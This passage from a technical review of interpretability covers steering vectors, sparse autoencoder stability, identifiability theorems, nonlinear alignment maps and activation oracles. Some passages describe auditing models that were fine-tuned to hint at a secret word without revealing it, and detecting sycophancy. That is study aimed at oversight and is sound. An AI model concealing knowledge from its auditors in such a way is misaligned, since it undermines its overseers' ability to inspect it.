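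A small difference would not establish equivalence, even in a properly controlled comparison. With 100 independent scores in each condition, two identical conditions would show an average absolute d of about 0.11 by chance, which is close to the published values. The 95% interval for a single comparison would extend 0.28 in each direction, so the true difference could be well above the threshold. To claim equivalence, researchers need to set a margin in advance and show that the whole interval falls inside it. For a margin of 0.2, that takes about 200 scores per condition even if the measured difference is zero.

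Some results exceeded the threshold anyway. With 50 random directions per trait, the average was 0.29 and 0.27 for sentiment and 0.24 for politeness in Llama. When the test prompts resembled those used to compute v, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath blame noisy classifiers, but dividing by the standard deviation already accounts for noise.

The theorem still holds for any direction that later layers never use. No one has measured how many such directions Llama and Qwen have. A direct test would be to compute J on many prompts, find the directions with the smallest effect on all of them, and add vectors of the same length as v along those directions.

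Such a test should also try several vector lengths, because a short random vector can have little effect in a model where a longer one would change the output. The post *finding features in transformers contrastive directions* found that, in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, small pushes along any direction had little effect on the output. Pushes along differences of means began to change the output substantially at much smaller sizes than pushes along random directions.

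### Different vectors for one task, one behaviour from different vectors

Function vectors provide better evidence that different vectors can pass the same test, because they demonstrably affect the model's behavior. A function vector makes a model carry out a task it would otherwise have to infer from examples in the prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares function vectors for the same concept taken from open-ended questions and from multiple-choice questions. Both kinds make the model perform the task, but they are nearly orthogonal. Each works best on prompts in the format it came from, so testing on a different format can reveal differences between vectors that testing on one format would miss.

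*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports five vectors, named autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. They were nearly orthogonal, with pairwise cosines of at most 0.086, but all five shifted behaviour along a common axis, roughly how much the model acted on its own initiative. An analyst who tested only the deference vector, and only for its effect on initiative, might have labelled it "autonomy" with the sign reversed.

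### Small networks with every explanation listed

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided sampling error by using networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Each explanation paired an algorithm made of logic gates with a mapping between the network's units and the intermediate values they represented.

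They called two explanations incompatible if both accounted for the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but described different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Under this definition, a description of a computer's circuits is compatible with a description of its software.

They started from algorithms and looked for units whose values behaved like an algorithm's intermediate values when swapped between inputs. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and each fitted perfectly in several places. They also started from the network and looked for smaller subnetworks that computed XOR on their own, and found many that made no errors. They then asked which logic gate each unit in such a subnetwork could be computing, and again found several valid answers.

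Even a single unit can be interpreted in more than one way. If its value is the sum of two inputs, A and B, that are each 0 or 1, it takes the values 0, 1 and 2. With a cut-off at 0.5 it computes "A or B", and with a cut-off at 1.5 it computes "A and B". The unit alone gives no reason to prefer either cut-off. A complete explanation must also fit what later units do with the value, but in the trained networks more than one explanation still met that requirement.

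XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few cases that could rule out an explanation. Larger tasks impose more constraints, but larger networks also contain more candidate explanations, and the experiment doesn't show which grows faster. It does show that more than one explanation can get a perfect score under these criteria.

### Autoencoders from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers often treat the vectors in an autoencoder's dictionary, called features, as the concepts the model uses. If they are, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same features.

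Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. An autoencoder's features have no fixed order, so they used a matching algorithm to pair each feature in one run with a feature in the other. Each feature has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both its vectors were matched to the same feature in the other run, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

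Two training runs of a dictionary of about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two runs of a 131,000-feature dictionary on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's features appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Many unshared features still had good descriptions. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words.

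A year later, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features were active on fewer tokens and mostly responded to things like punctuation and word fragments. Deleting unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. More training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8%.

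Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but the subspace they spanned did, so they were not simply noise. To see how this could arise, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 20 features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. The autoencoders recovered the plane but learned different vectors within it. If a concept occupies a plane, there may therefore be no single vector that represents it.

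Even with identical dictionaries, the same activation can be written as a combination of different features. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first vector plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this ambiguity is unavoidable for some dictionaries. The cause is again a null space. The two descriptions have coefficients (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5), and the dictionary maps their difference, (3, 4, −5), to zero.

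The type of autoencoder strongly affects how stable the features are. In the GPT-2 experiment, an older design that penalises large coefficients had 81% stable and 0.3% unstable features, but it preserved only 83% of the activations' variance. The main design, which keeps a fixed number of features per token, preserved 89%. Newer methods are designed to achieve both stability and accurate reconstruction. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, drops the single-pass encoder and optimises the coefficients separately for every activation. *Position* proposes that developers routinely publish a score for agreement between runs, which reaches 1 when two dictionaries are identical apart from the order of their features.

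Agreement between runs is useful, but a procedure can make the same mistake every time. The "sentiment" vector, for example, was reproducible but mostly measured message length. Comparing runs can still expose features that have no basis in the model's training. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

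### When steering vectors and features disagree

Steering vectors and autoencoder features are two ways of finding the same concepts, so researchers can use one to check the other. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) used four methods to produce steering vectors for 950 concepts from AxBench and a set of security topics, at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. Shukla then decomposed each vector into autoencoder features and checked whether the feature for the intended concept was among the top 20.

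The best of the 20 combinations of method and layer recovered the right feature for only 0.4% of the concepts, or about four in 950. Twenty random picks from a dictionary of 16,384 features, a common size, would find the right one for about one concept in 950. None of the combinations beat chance after correction for the number of tests. Vectors computed directly from activations did line up with some features, but mostly with those for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most and were nearly orthogonal to the features for their concepts.

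Shukla treats this as a failure of the steering vectors, and it may be one. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace that was clearly misnamed "arithmetic truth", because it controlled the model's verdict whether or not that verdict was correct. The search method DAS found this subspace in three language models that judged whether sums were correct, and it could turn wrong verdicts into right ones. On new examples, a probe on the subspace predicted the model's own verdict perfectly but predicted the true answer no better than chance.

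But a missing match could equally be due to the features. AxBench takes each concept from the description of a feature, and those descriptions are unreliable. Wu and colleagues found that features chosen with labelled texts detected concepts far better than features chosen by description. A steering vector for "baseball" may contain the feature that actually detects baseball and still fail the test because the label is attached to a different feature. The features in a dictionary also depend on the training seed, so a missing match may reflect the particular training run more than the vector.

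The decomposition itself may also be misleading. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct whole activations as sums of features with no negative coefficients, but a steering vector is a difference between activations. A vector that makes text less formal might be minus 1 times a "formal" feature, which the autoencoder cannot represent. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) investigates why such direct decompositions mislead. It cites an earlier experiment on GPT-2 XL in which removing features that looked irrelevant sometimes made steering work better.

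There is also independent evidence that autoencoder features are a poor standard. In the perturbation experiments on Gemma, Llama and Qwen, pushes along these features mostly had effects similar to pushes along random directions, while pushes along differences of means had distinct effects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) examined 90 autoencoders trained on three models and found a weak rank correlation, about 0.30, between how interpretable an autoencoder's features were and how well they steered.

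A positive control would help separate these explanations. One could take a feature's own vector, add as much noise as a typical steering vector contains, and see whether the decomposition finds the feature. If it doesn't, we can infer little about steering vectors from its failure on 950 concepts. One could also repeat the test with autoencoders trained from several seeds, and count a concept as recovered if any feature that detects it in labelled texts ranks near the top.

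### What restores uniqueness

No theorem can identify a vector completely, because doubling a vector and halving the steering strength changes nothing, and a method that works without labels can't determine which of its vectors to call "animal". The best available guarantees therefore identify the vectors except for their scale and order. They all work by adding information that the usual tests lack.

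The simplest addition is to change a known concept in the text. In the two-entry network, animal sentences were longer than the others, and the difference of means was (2, 2). Rewriting each animal sentence to be about a plant, without changing its length, would give (2, 0). The analyst can name this vector because they know what changed. But this requires texts that differ in exactly one respect, which are hard to write for a concept like honesty.

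#### Diverse datasets

Rajendran and colleagues ask what one can learn from datasets that someone has filtered by concept, such as all photographs and then only those of large objects. In their setting, hidden variables Z generate the data X through an unknown function, X = f(Z). A concept is a direction a in the hidden space, and the amount of it in a given case is a·Z. To filter for the amount b, one keeps cases whose amount is close to b, with some random error. Their theorem assumes that

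1. f is differentiable and never produces the same data from two different values of Z;
2. the directions of the n concepts are linearly independent;
3. the filtering error follows a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ²;
4. the datasets are diverse enough, in a sense given below;
5. for any two concepts, some dataset filters on the first and not on the second.

Then any other model that generates the same datasets must assign the same amount of each concept to each case, except that the concepts may be in a different order and each may have a different scale and zero point.

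The fourth assumption concerns two tables, M and B, each with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each concept. An entry in M is 1/σ² if the dataset filters on the concept and 0 if it does not. B is the same table with each 1/σ² replaced by b/σ², where b is the amount filtered for. M must have rank n, and some set of row weights must make every column of M sum to 0 but no column of B sum to 0.

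When size is the only concept and the two filtered datasets are at amounts b₁ and b₂, the weights 1 and −1 give 0 for M and (b₁ − b₂)/σ² for B. The condition therefore holds as long as b₁ and b₂ differ. This example needs three datasets: unfiltered photographs, photographs of small objects and photographs of large ones. For n concepts, the theorem needs at least n + 2 datasets, so five concepts require at least seven, even if the hidden space has 1,000 dimensions. Recovering that entire space would typically take about 1,000 datasets.

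The theorem identifies the amounts, but it identifies the directions only up to an invertible linear map of the hidden space. Like the softmax rule, it therefore does not determine the angles between concepts. In tests on artificial data with two to four concepts, the correlation between the recovered and true amounts was 0.86 to 0.98.

#### Sparse shifts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. From "pretty pink round matte frame" to "ugly grey round metallic frame", the colour, the texture and the verdict change while the shape and the object stay the same. Their autoencoder rewrites the *difference* between the two activations, using as few vectors as possible. The theorem assumes that

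1. activations are a linear function of the concepts;
2. the vectors of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than dimensions;
3. the changes in the data cover every combination of these concepts, in the sense that they span the whole space;
4. for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in all the others, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

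If the autoencoder is allowed to use, on average, as many vectors per pair as there are concepts that actually change, its best solution consists of the true concept vectors, possibly reordered and rescaled.

The sparsity limit helps distinguish the true vectors from others that reconstruct the differences equally well. Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0) for "French" and (1, 1) for "female", and each pair of texts changes one of the two. Each difference then needs only one vector. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reconstruct every difference perfectly, but a change of gender needs both, so the average number of vectors per pair rises to 1.5 if half the pairs change gender. The fourth assumption excludes the case where language and gender always change together by independently varying amounts. In that case, both sets would need two vectors per pair, so the limit would no longer favour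 the true one.

Joshi and colleagues scored how well each method's vectors tracked the known concepts, where 1 is perfect. On word pairs from Gemma-2-2B with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a large published autoencoder and 0.77 for a linear probe trained with labels. On real texts, the advantage was often smaller. For refusal, their method scored 0.62, the published autoencoder 0.61, and the labelled probe 0.90.

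#### Independence

The oldest way to get a unique answer is to assume that the hidden quantities are independent. This isn't enough if they are normally distributed with equal variance, because their joint distribution is then a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, and no amount of data reveals the original axes. Most other distributions have corners or spikes that show where the axes are. Concepts in text are rarely independent, since later words depend on earlier ones. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes independence only for what remains after accounting for the concepts' influence on each other. It proves that the concepts can be recovered, up to order and rescaling, if each concept influences few others and these influences vary enough.

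#### Which conditions can one check?

| Condition | Check in a real model |
|---|---|
| Datasets or pairs vary in the right combinations of concepts | Possible if the analyst built them; not for ordinary text, where nobody knows all that changed |
| Concept vectors are linearly independent | Possible for the vectors already estimated |
| Activations are linear in the concepts | Partly, by predicting combinations left out of training |
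| The average number of concepts that change per pair | Possible only for constructed pairs |
| Hidden variables never produce the same data twice; filtering errors are normal | Not possible, since nobody observes the hidden variables |
| Features that occur together are distinct enough | Possible on any trained autoencoder |

The last condition, from Nelson and colleagues, applies to any weighted sum of the features active in two randomly chosen activations. The sum's squared length must be between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of its coefficients z, for a small δ. The dictionary with (0.6, 0.8) fails because the coefficients (3, 4, −5) have a squared length of 50 but produce a sum of length zero. If the combinations of features that occur together also vary enough, the condition makes the coefficients nearly unique.

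Even when the assumptions hold, the theorems for autoencoders describe the best possible solution, and training may stop at a worse one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to this. Running the method several times is therefore still necessary.

### Does uniqueness matter?

The existence of several vectors that pass the same test matters for claims about *where* a concept is. "Honesty is this direction at layer 16" is false or at least unsupported if a perpendicular direction passes the same tests. This matters most in practice when someone deletes a direction to erase a concept, because they need to know that no other direction serves the same function. Nelson and colleagues regard agreement between runs as a bare minimum for using autoencoders in oversight, because if two runs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

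Many researchers think it matters much less for prediction and control that several vectors can pass the same test. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a list of what the model really uses. Méloux and colleagues see a case for accepting an explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it, even if a rival does equally well. They add that anyone who wants a sense of understanding may need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence at once. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the problem with steering vectors as one of interpretation, not usefulness.

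Joshi and colleagues disagree, at least about control in new situations. They used words for occupations to learn a vector for switching from English to French, then applied it to words for household objects. Their vectors still worked, while those from ordinary autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. But another of their results is evidence against their view. When they gave their autoencoder more vectors than there were concepts, it steered more accurately, although it matched the true concepts substantially less well.

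The three-entry example shows why both sides are partly right. On the first prompt, v and v + v₀ changed the scores by the same amount, so a user who only saw prompts like it would have no reason to care which vector was right. On the second prompt, v changed the scores by (2, 1) and v + v₀ changed them by (3, 1). Whether a user can ignore the difference depends on how much the user's prompts differ from those in the test.

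When tests can't narrow the candidates down to one vector, an analyst can still report the whole set that passes. In GPT-2, individual unstable features appeared or disappeared depending on the random seed, but the subspace they spanned changed little. Saying that the concept lies somewhere in a subspace is a weaker claim than identifying it with one vector, but other people can reproduce it.

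## Testing black-box functions

Even after finding the subspace that represents a concept, we still need to know how the concept's values are arranged in it. The values of some concepts form a loop or a spiral, so no single direction is enough to read them. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and spirals for the numbers that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 3 8B use in two-digit addition. Reading such values requires a more flexible function than a dot product, and that flexibility makes the function harder to test.

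### Circles and spirals

Put the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Their scores along the first axis are

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The score falls until Thursday and then rises again, so Tuesday ties with Sunday. A slight turn of the axis breaks the ties, but the days then rank Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every other direction also mixes the two sides of the circle.

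A single direction can still detect Monday, the only day that scores above 0.8, but it can't detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because a threshold cuts the circle into two unbroken arcs and those three days aren't adjacent. The angle around the circle, which depends on both coordinates, distinguishes all seven days. Divided by 51.4 degrees, it is 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on up to 6 for Sunday.

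When a model represents a concept along a spiral, a single direction may capture only part of it. Suppose a model places the number n at (cos 36n°, sin 36n°, n/10). The third coordinate ranks the numbers by size, and the angle formed by the first two gives the last digit, so 17 and 27 have the same angle. A vector for size would pass a ranking test but miss the last digit.

Neither case needs a black-box function, because two or three linear scores and a known formula are enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model that represents a variable in a truly nonlinear way. In these models, the known representations that don't fit in a single direction occupy a flat subspace with several dimensions.

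Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that the circles of days and months in Mistral 7B, which look round in two-dimensional plots, also bend through a third dimension. They suggest that this bending lets later layers compute more with linear scores. If early, middle and late years sit at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, no single threshold separates the middle years from the others. If the line bends so that they sit at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), a threshold on the second coordinate does.

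When activations form a curve, their order along it needs a separate test. Modell and colleagues tested this with GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the distance from 1900 along the links. The rank correlation between this distance and the year was above 0.99, so the curve has the right order, although word co-occurrence might also produce that order.

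### Functions of activations and functions of parameters

The functions above are functions of activations, which take an activation and return a concept value for one input. A function of parameters takes a model's weights and returns one value for the whole model, such as "this model flatters its users". Its examples are models, so held-out sentences can't test it. The analyst has to train some models to have the property and others not to, build the function on some of these models and score it on the rest.

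The number of models then limits the precision of the result. If the function classifies 18 of 20 held-out models correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 68% to 99%, no matter how many prompts the analyst used.

The models without the property need careful selection. Suppose an analyst fine-tunes 40 models on flattering answers and compares them with 40 models without fine-tuning. A function that detects only whether a model was fine-tuned would score 100%. The comparison models therefore need fine-tuning on other material, and some held-out flattering models should be trained on a different data set from the models used to build the function.

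Different weights can also produce the same outputs. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections reorders the weights but doesn't change any output, so a function whose value changes after the swap doesn't measure what the model does. Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its order of units, so a test that uses only these models would probably miss this fault.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) mentions one function of parameters, by Goel and colleagues, who trained language models to describe the effect of a LoRA adapter (a small set of weight changes that fine-tunes a model). The paper's own functions, called activation oracles, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To test them on held-out models, Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from an original model and then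 applied it, unchanged, to fine-tuned copies of that model.

One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The prompts did not contain the word either. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. If all 20 words differ, an oracle that always gives the same answer would score at most 5%. Ordinary chat made up 90% of the fine-tuning data, which reduces the risk that narrow training leaves an unusually obvious trace.

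A second test used six models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt. An auditing program that used its answers averaged 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject of the training. An existing method for comparing models did equally well.

The secret-word test is good evidence that the oracle can recover something stored in a model's weights, but it is less informative about how often the oracle reports a secret word when there is none. The oracle was not trained to express uncertainty and often answers when it should not, so a full evaluation also needs models that have no secret word.

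### Any network can match any algorithm

A flexible enough function can compute the concept itself. If every sentence produces a different activation, a lookup table can return the right label for each one, even if the network doesn't use the concept. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that requiring the network's output to respond to interventions doesn't solve this problem when the function is unrestricted.

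In a swap, a rotation picks out the coordinates that the analyst copies from a source input to a base input. Sutter and colleagues replace the rotation with any invertible function φ:

h′ = φ⁻¹[(I − Π)φ(h_b) + Πφ(h_s)]

They call φ an alignment map because it matches coordinates to the intermediate values of a proposed algorithm. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm does after the corresponding swap. The theorem assumes that

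1. one can list all possible inputs, as one can list all finite texts;
2. different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
3. at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it;
4. the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order;
5. the network solves the task.

Then for any algorithm that solves the task, some φ gives a perfect score.

For example, a network receives two inputs, A and B, and must output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its activation has two entries, and it outputs 1 if the first entry is between 1.5 and 3.5.

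| A, B | Activation | First map: (A, B) | Second map: (equal?, A) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

If an algorithm stores A and B separately, copying A from the source "1, 0" to the base "0, 1" gives it A = 1 and B = 1, so it outputs 0. In the network, the first map turns the source and base activations into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), which φ⁻¹ turns into (4, 0), and the network also outputs 0. No rotation can produce this output, because a swap along any single direction leaves the first entry between 2 and 3, where the network outputs 1.

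The second map fits a different algorithm, which checks whether A and B are equal and outputs the opposite. Both maps score perfectly on the same network, which uses its activation only to check whether one number lies in a range.

### Alignment with networks that cannot do the task

In practice φ has to be learned from data, so researchers may not find a perfect map even when one exists. Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map: selections of individual units, rotations, and invertible neural networks of various sizes.

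In one experiment, researchers used a formula that a network can compute in two ways, as "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" or as "Q and (P or R)". They trained a small network to use the first. When they tested for each algorithm using rotations, the first had a near-perfect score and the second scored about 75%. With neural-network maps, which are more flexible, the scores were almost equal and no longer clearly showed which algorithm the network used. The results were similar when they trained a network to use the second algorithm.

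They also used the sentences in which one of two people hands something to the other and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Among Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Neural-network maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The maps could also align it, though less accurately, with the fully trained small models that failed the task.

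The theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task. The map probably learned the task itself. Training adjusted φ on a million swaps until the altered activation produced the right name, and an invertible map can both read the names and write an activation that leads to the answer.

### Limits, description length and new names

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, but allowing only rotations assumes that the representation is linear. In the largest Pythia model, rotations came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their score rose as the model itself improved. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favours linear maps but say that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have learned some of the task.

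A second approach is to score accuracy and complexity together, as control tasks and description length do for probes. Sutter and colleagues see the same trade-off in alignment maps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even at the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Tracking the smallest map that works therefore exposes a change during training that we would miss if we measured only the largest map's accuracy. Description length would measure both the map and its errors in bits, but the total would still depend on how one chooses to encode the map.

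Testing on new inputs has so far given the clearest separation between trained and untrained models. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the neural-network map remained perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. The earlier success on untrained models had probably depended on memorising names.

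This evidence comes from one model and one task. A map that generalises has done more than memorise its examples, but it may still apply its own rule to information that the network stores without using.

### Language models that describe activations

The most flexible functions in use are language models that answer questions about activations in words. An analyst can turn any named concept into a question, such as "Is this text about an animal?". In an activation oracle, the question follows some placeholder tokens, and the program adds one activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

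h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions, questions about instructions to the model, and predictions of neighbouring words.

A reader's correct answer may not be evidence about the model under study. If the text is "The otter dived", a reader that recovers the word "otter" from the activations can infer the rest. The input-only baseline measures how well a language model answers the same question when given the text instead of the activations. If the baseline does as well as the reader, the test can't show that the reader found anything beyond the text.

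Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this baseline on questions that earlier work had used, such as which currency a country has. These are the average shares of correct answers over six kinds of question:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reader, given activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained reader, given one activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
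| Ordinary model, given the text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama given only this reconstruction answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same share as the trained reader. The trained reader's success could therefore come from recovering the text, which the analyst already has.

To separate what the two models had learned, they fine-tuned a target model on biographies of fictional people with invented attributes. The readers got none of these attributes right, although the target had learned them. They then trained only the reader on the biographies. Its answers matched the biographies 27% of the time on average, even though the target had not been trained on them. Guessing may explain part of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a reader that reported only information from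 the target should not have given any of these answers.

Karvonen and colleagues got a better result with more varied training data. They fine-tuned target models on 100 fictional people whose attributes could not be guessed from their names, then gave each target only the sentence "My name is" with a name. The oracles, which had not learned the biographies, were about 14% accurate for the open models, up from about 5% without oracle training, and 35% accurate for Claude Haiku 3.5. They therefore recovered some facts that only the targets had learned, but missed most of them, even though the targets correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people.

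By June 2026, the evidence was still mixed. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to write questions that the text alone would not answer. They used a language model to split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part, while the oracle received only activations from the first. When the question was why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when given the full text. This result comes from one task. On another set of difficult questions about reasoning, specially trained oracles consistently failed to beat linear probes.

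The scoring method can also make a reader look worse than it is. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, yet its AUC was 0.83. In a test for secret words, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the cases remained.

Another control is to have a different model read the activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models learn to describe their own features better than other models do, and attributes this to privileged access. The advantage may also come from a model already using the coordinate system its activations are written in. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it answered 0 to 20% of questions correctly, compared with 41 to 84% for Llama.

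### Descriptions that can rebuild the activation

A description would be more convincing if one could recover the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. They measured success by

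fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

which is 0 for always predicting the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on their question-answering tests too, so they use those tests to compare versions of their own system.

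As with steering vectors, very different candidates can pass the same test, so a good reconstruction does not show that the description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that used deliberately false descriptions as the initial training examples. After full training, this system explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained one, but only 0.7% of its claims fitted the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal system. Both usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction.

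Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues indicated in Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number. They took the description of an activation from the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. Since the edit didn't name an answer, the description apparently captured something that affects the choice.

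### A procedure for scoring a black-box function

1. **Restrict the class.** Decide in advance which functions are allowed, starting with a linear score, and report the result for each size as well as the best result.
2. **Use an untrained model.** Fit the same class of function to activations from a copy with random weights. For a function of parameters, the equivalent is a set of models fine-tuned on unrelated material.
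3. **Run the input-only baseline.** Give the text to a function at least as capable as the one under test. For a claim about a whole model, also try to get the answer by prompting alone. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the best prompting method had the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is", and it beat their oracle on one of three kinds of secret.
4. **Hold out more than sentences.** Test on new words, names and topics, or on new models from different training data.
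5. **Intervene.** Change the activation so that the function returns another value, and check that the model's output changes accordingly while unrelated concepts stay the same. Repeat this on the untrained copy. For a function of parameters, train the property away and see whether the value falls.

For a concept such as "animal", the input-only baseline may be nearly perfect because the text contains the answer, so inputs that the model gets wrong are a better test. Li and colleagues similarly suggest using inputs on which the target and the reader would give different answers. If a model treats teddy bears as animals, a function that reads the model should return "animal" for them, while one that infers the answer from the text should not.

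An invented comparison of two functions for "animal" shows how the results fit together:

| | Linear function | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on new sentences | 90% | 97% |
| Same, fitted to an untrained copy | 65% | 94% |
| Correct on new animals | 88% | 71% |
| Matches the model's answer where the model is wrong | 80% | 15% |
| Swaps that change the output as intended | 75% | 90% |
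| Same, on an untrained copy | 4% | 85% |

Neither function's score in the first row is strong evidence, because a language model that reads the text gets 98% of the new sentences right. The large network scores higher than the linear function on new sentences and on swaps, but it does almost as well on an untrained model. Only the linear function tracks the trained model's mistakes, though it is less accurate.
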